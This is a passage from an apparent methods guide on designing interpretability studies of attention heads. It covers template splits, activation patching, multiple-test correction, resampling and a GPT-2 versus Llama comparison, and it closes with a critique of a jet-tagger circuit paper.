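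In the redesigned study, each model must prefer the right name on at least 90% of the pairs and have an average gap of at least 1 between the clean and corrupted logit differences. The researcher has to measure both on the study's own prompts rather than rely on published figures, which vary. For GPT-2 small on IOI, Mueller and colleagues report an accuracy of 92%, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7%.

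### Separate templates for finding and testing

The researcher writes 20 templates and makes ten prompt pairs from each, for a total of 200 pairs. The templates differ in their opening clause, verb and name order, and some mention "Mary" a second time. This step probably takes the most work. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit analysis, describes constructing well-formed pairs as the practical bottleneck that has largely limited circuit searches to a few standard tasks.

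Ten templates are for finding heads and ten are for testing them. The two halves also use different names, places and objects, so a head can't do well on the second half just because it responds to particular words in the first.

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues is a good model for this separation. They divided 43 IOI templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places into four groups with no overlap, and generated 10,000 prompts from each group. Researchers use the training set to find circuits and the validation set to adjust their methods. They can try new methods quickly on a public test set, but it becomes part of the search if they keep adjusting a method until it does well there. The fourth set is private, and researchers submit their circuits to a server that scores them on it.

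Small datasets can be divided too. For one multiple-choice task, Mueller and colleagues had only 260 questions, which they split into 110 for training and 50 for each of the other sets.

A large test set can still cover few sentence forms. If the four IOI groups are about equal, each has around 11 templates. At an intraclass correlation of 0.5 within templates, 10,000 prompts from one group give only about as much evidence for a claim about new templates as 22 independent prompts would.

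The same limit applies to the redesigned study. With ten test templates, ten pairs from each, a ρ of 0.5 and a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.5, the 95% interval for a head's mean effect is ±27%. Twenty templates with five pairs each would narrow it to ±18% for the same number of runs.

### Patching the heads and resampling the scores

The researcher patches each head's clean activation into the corrupted run. For 144 heads and 200 pairs, this takes 28,800 patched runs, plus 400 unpatched ones. The researcher saves the logits of both names from every run. The clean runs also provide an attention map for each head.

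Before averaging, the researcher compares the rankings from different templates. If the rankings fall into two groups, as the subject-verb agreement circuits of Wu and colleagues did, the study should report a separate list of heads for each group.

The researcher then takes the ten heads with the largest average effects on the finding templates and measures each one on the test templates. The Holm correction for multiple tests now has to cover only these ten heads. The researcher compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping when a p-value exceeds its threshold. With ten test templates, the head with the smallest p-value needs a mean effect about 3.7 standard errors from zero to pass. If all 144 heads were tested, it would need one more than five standard errors from zero.

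To see how much the list depends on the templates, the researcher draws ten templates with replacement from the finding half, keeps each template's pairs together, and ranks the heads again. Repeating this 1,000 times needs no new model runs, because the patching scores are already saved. The researcher then counts how often each head makes the top ten and measures how much the lists overlap. Two lists that differ in one head share 9 of 11 heads, an overlap of 0.82, and two that differ in two heads share 8 of 12, an overlap of 0.67. The threshold of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest therefore allows a typical pair of lists to differ in only one head.

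Testing the resampled lists does need more runs. Patching each of the 1,000 lists as a group on the 100 test pairs would take 100,000 runs, while testing 20 of them would take 2,000. Testing 20 is worth doing if the lists differ, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that circuits with different edges could work equally well.

### Random sets, a second metric and a second reference

Patching the chosen ten heads together takes one run per test pair, or 100 runs. The 99 random sets take 9,900 more. If the chosen heads were no better than random ones, they would beat all 99 sets about once in 100 studies. A researcher with less compute could use 19 random sets, which takes 1,900 runs but raises that chance to about once in 20.

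Both names' logits are already saved, so the researcher can add a second metric without running the model again. This metric is the rise in the right name's logit alone, which can be compared with the change in the logit difference. A head that raises both names' logits equally will affect the right name's logit but not the logit difference. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* used two similar metrics for verb agreement. Among languages that conjugate verbs, the important heads were more alike when the metric measured the contrast between two verb forms than when it measured the right form alone. Reporting only one metric would have given a different impression of how much the languages share.

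The researcher could use the two corrupted prompts that Zhang and Nanda compared, one with the names swapped and one with new names. Adding the second takes 29,000 more patching runs, since the clean activations are already available. The two rankings will probably differ, as theirs did, so the researcher has to state in the plan which one the claim concerns. A head that appears in both rankings, as their head 9.9 did, supports a broader claim.

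### Comparing GPT-2 small with Llama-3.2-1B

The comparison needs names that are one token in both models. Mueller and colleagues checked this in every model they tested by putting each name after "I am" in a prompt.

The researcher next defines a function without using head numbers. The roles that Haklay and colleagues list for the IOI heads can be turned into tests, since they describe where a head acts, where it attends and what it contributes. For a name mover, the test could require that:

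- the head attends more to the right name than to the wrong one from the last token
- it continues to do so when the names change places
- patching it raises the right name's logit.

The researcher applies the test to all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and all 512 in Llama-3.2-1B, and reports how many pass in each model overall and among the top ten. The researcher also reports the raw changes in logits alongside the percentages.

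Patching every Llama head on 200 pairs takes 102,400 patched runs and 400 unpatched ones. The search may not find a small set of important heads. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026), which studied how models compare numbers, found that Qwen models used localised attention heads, while in other families the relevant information emerged much earlier and was spread across components.

If both models have heads that pass, the study can show that they share a type of head, but not that they share a circuit. If only one model has them, the study can't show why, because the two models differ in size, architecture and training data.

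### What each change buys

The original study needed 20 runs, one clean and one corrupted for each of five pairs in two models, and the full redesign needs 173,000. The table ranks the changes by how much they improve the study relative to the number of runs they add. The ranking is a judgement, and patching ranks above several steps that need no extra runs because those steps depend on its results.

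| Rank | Change | Extra model runs | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix the claim and analysis beforehand | none | a result that can count against the claim |
| 2 | Spread the pairs over many templates | none | evidence about more than one sentence form |
| 3 | Find heads and test them on different templates | none | effect sizes that selection has not inflated |
| 4 | Patch every head in GPT-2 small | 29,200 | evidence of cause for each head |
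| 5 | Add a second metric | none | a check on what the patch changed |
| 6 | Resample by template | none, or 2,000 to test 20 lists | the uncertainty in the list of heads |
| 7 | Patch the ten heads together and compare random sets | 10,000 | a test of whether these heads are special |
| 8 | Add a second corrupted prompt | 29,000 | heads that the first prompt hides |
| 9 | Patch every head in Llama-3.2-1B | 102,800 | a comparison with one other model |

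Mahale's results support using a second metric, since the choice of metric affected the conclusions more than any other setting did.

Llama-3.2-1B has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, so each run takes roughly ten times as much compute. The comparison would therefore use about 94% of the study's compute. A researcher who only wants to know how GPT-2 small does the task can leave out the comparison.

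Using only two pairs from each of the 20 templates would also reduce the main patching from 29,200 runs to 5,840. If ρ and the CV are both 0.5, this would widen the interval on the test half only from ±27% to ±31%.

### A real study with 16 heads

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) studies a small transformer that classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, by whether they came from a top quark. The model has 16 attention heads in four layers, few enough for the researchers to examine each one.

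They trained the model with five random seeds and reported a mean and standard deviation for every head. Removing the most important head, L0H1 (head 1 in layer 0), lowered the model's logit difference by 1.49 ± 0.05. They selected the six most important heads, removed the other ten, and compared the result with those for 200 random sets of six. They tried a second way of corrupting the jets, and all six heads' effects kept the same sign. Many studies of larger models include fewer of these checks.

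Rai and Ganguly measure performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random top-quark jet above a random other jet. The full model scores 0.979 and the six chosen heads score 0.953, which they report as 97.3% of full performance. Guessing scores 0.5, so the six heads keep 94% of the full model's gain over guessing. The random sets averaged 0.869, and eight of the 200 did at least as well as the chosen heads.

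Rai and Ganguly did not test whether a smaller circuit would be enough. They traced connections only in the model from seed 0 and only among the six chosen heads. They also chose the heads and scored the circuit on the same test set, although they had 50,000 separate validation jets. This probably inflated the score very little, because they chose from only 16 heads using 5,000 jets. Choosing from 144 heads using five prompt pairs would inflate the score much more.

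Rai and Ganguly report a consistent ranking of heads across seeds but describe no step that matches heads between models. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so if the five models had started from independent random weights, the most important of the four heads in layer 0 would have the same number in all five about once in 256 cases. The models may have shared their starting weights, in which case the small standard deviations would understate how much retraining can change the circuit.

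The patching percentages also have a very small denominator, the gap of −0.068 between the average logit difference on clean jets (0.021) and on corrupted ones (0.089). Patching L0H1 gave a recovery of 425%, but this is a change of only about 0.29 in the logit difference. Top-quark jets and other jets differ by about 6 on the same scale. The gap may be so small because the clean average mixes the two classes, whose positive and negative values largely cancel. Reporting the classes separately would have tested this.

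The results for removing pairs of heads suggest a software error. For all four pairs within a layer, removing both heads did the same damage as removing one of them, to within rounding. If the heads were redundant, as Rai and Ganguly interpret this, either could replace the other, and removing both should do more damage than removing one. The program may have removed only one head of each pair. If it used the same routine to isolate the six-head circuit, the 97.3% result needs checking too.

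### When the study cannot grow

A researcher limited to five prompt pairs can still take them from five templates instead of one without adding runs. If that is also impossible, the researcher has to narrow the claim. Each row of the table covers one weakness, so a study with several weaknesses has to accept all the corresponding limits.

| Weakness | Claim it rules out | Narrower claim that survives |
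|---|---|---|
| Five prompt pairs | a precise average effect over the task | the effect on each of the five pairs, listed separately |
| One template | the model does the task this way | the model showed this effect in sentences of this form |
| Attention averaged over heads | particular heads attend to the right name | the layer's mean attention to the name was this high |
| Attention without patching | the heads cause the answer | the heads attended to these tokens |
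| Same pairs used to find and measure heads | the top heads have effects of this size | these heads ranked highest on these pairs |
| One corrupted prompt | the heads matter for the whole task | the heads affect the difference between these two prompts |
| No random sets | the chosen heads are better than others | patching them together restored this share of the gap |
| Very different baselines | a head matters more in one model than in the other | patching changed each model's logit difference by this amount |
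| Heads not matched by function | the models share a circuit | each model has heads with measured effects on the task |
| One trained copy of each model | the architecture produces this circuit | this trained model has heads with these effects |
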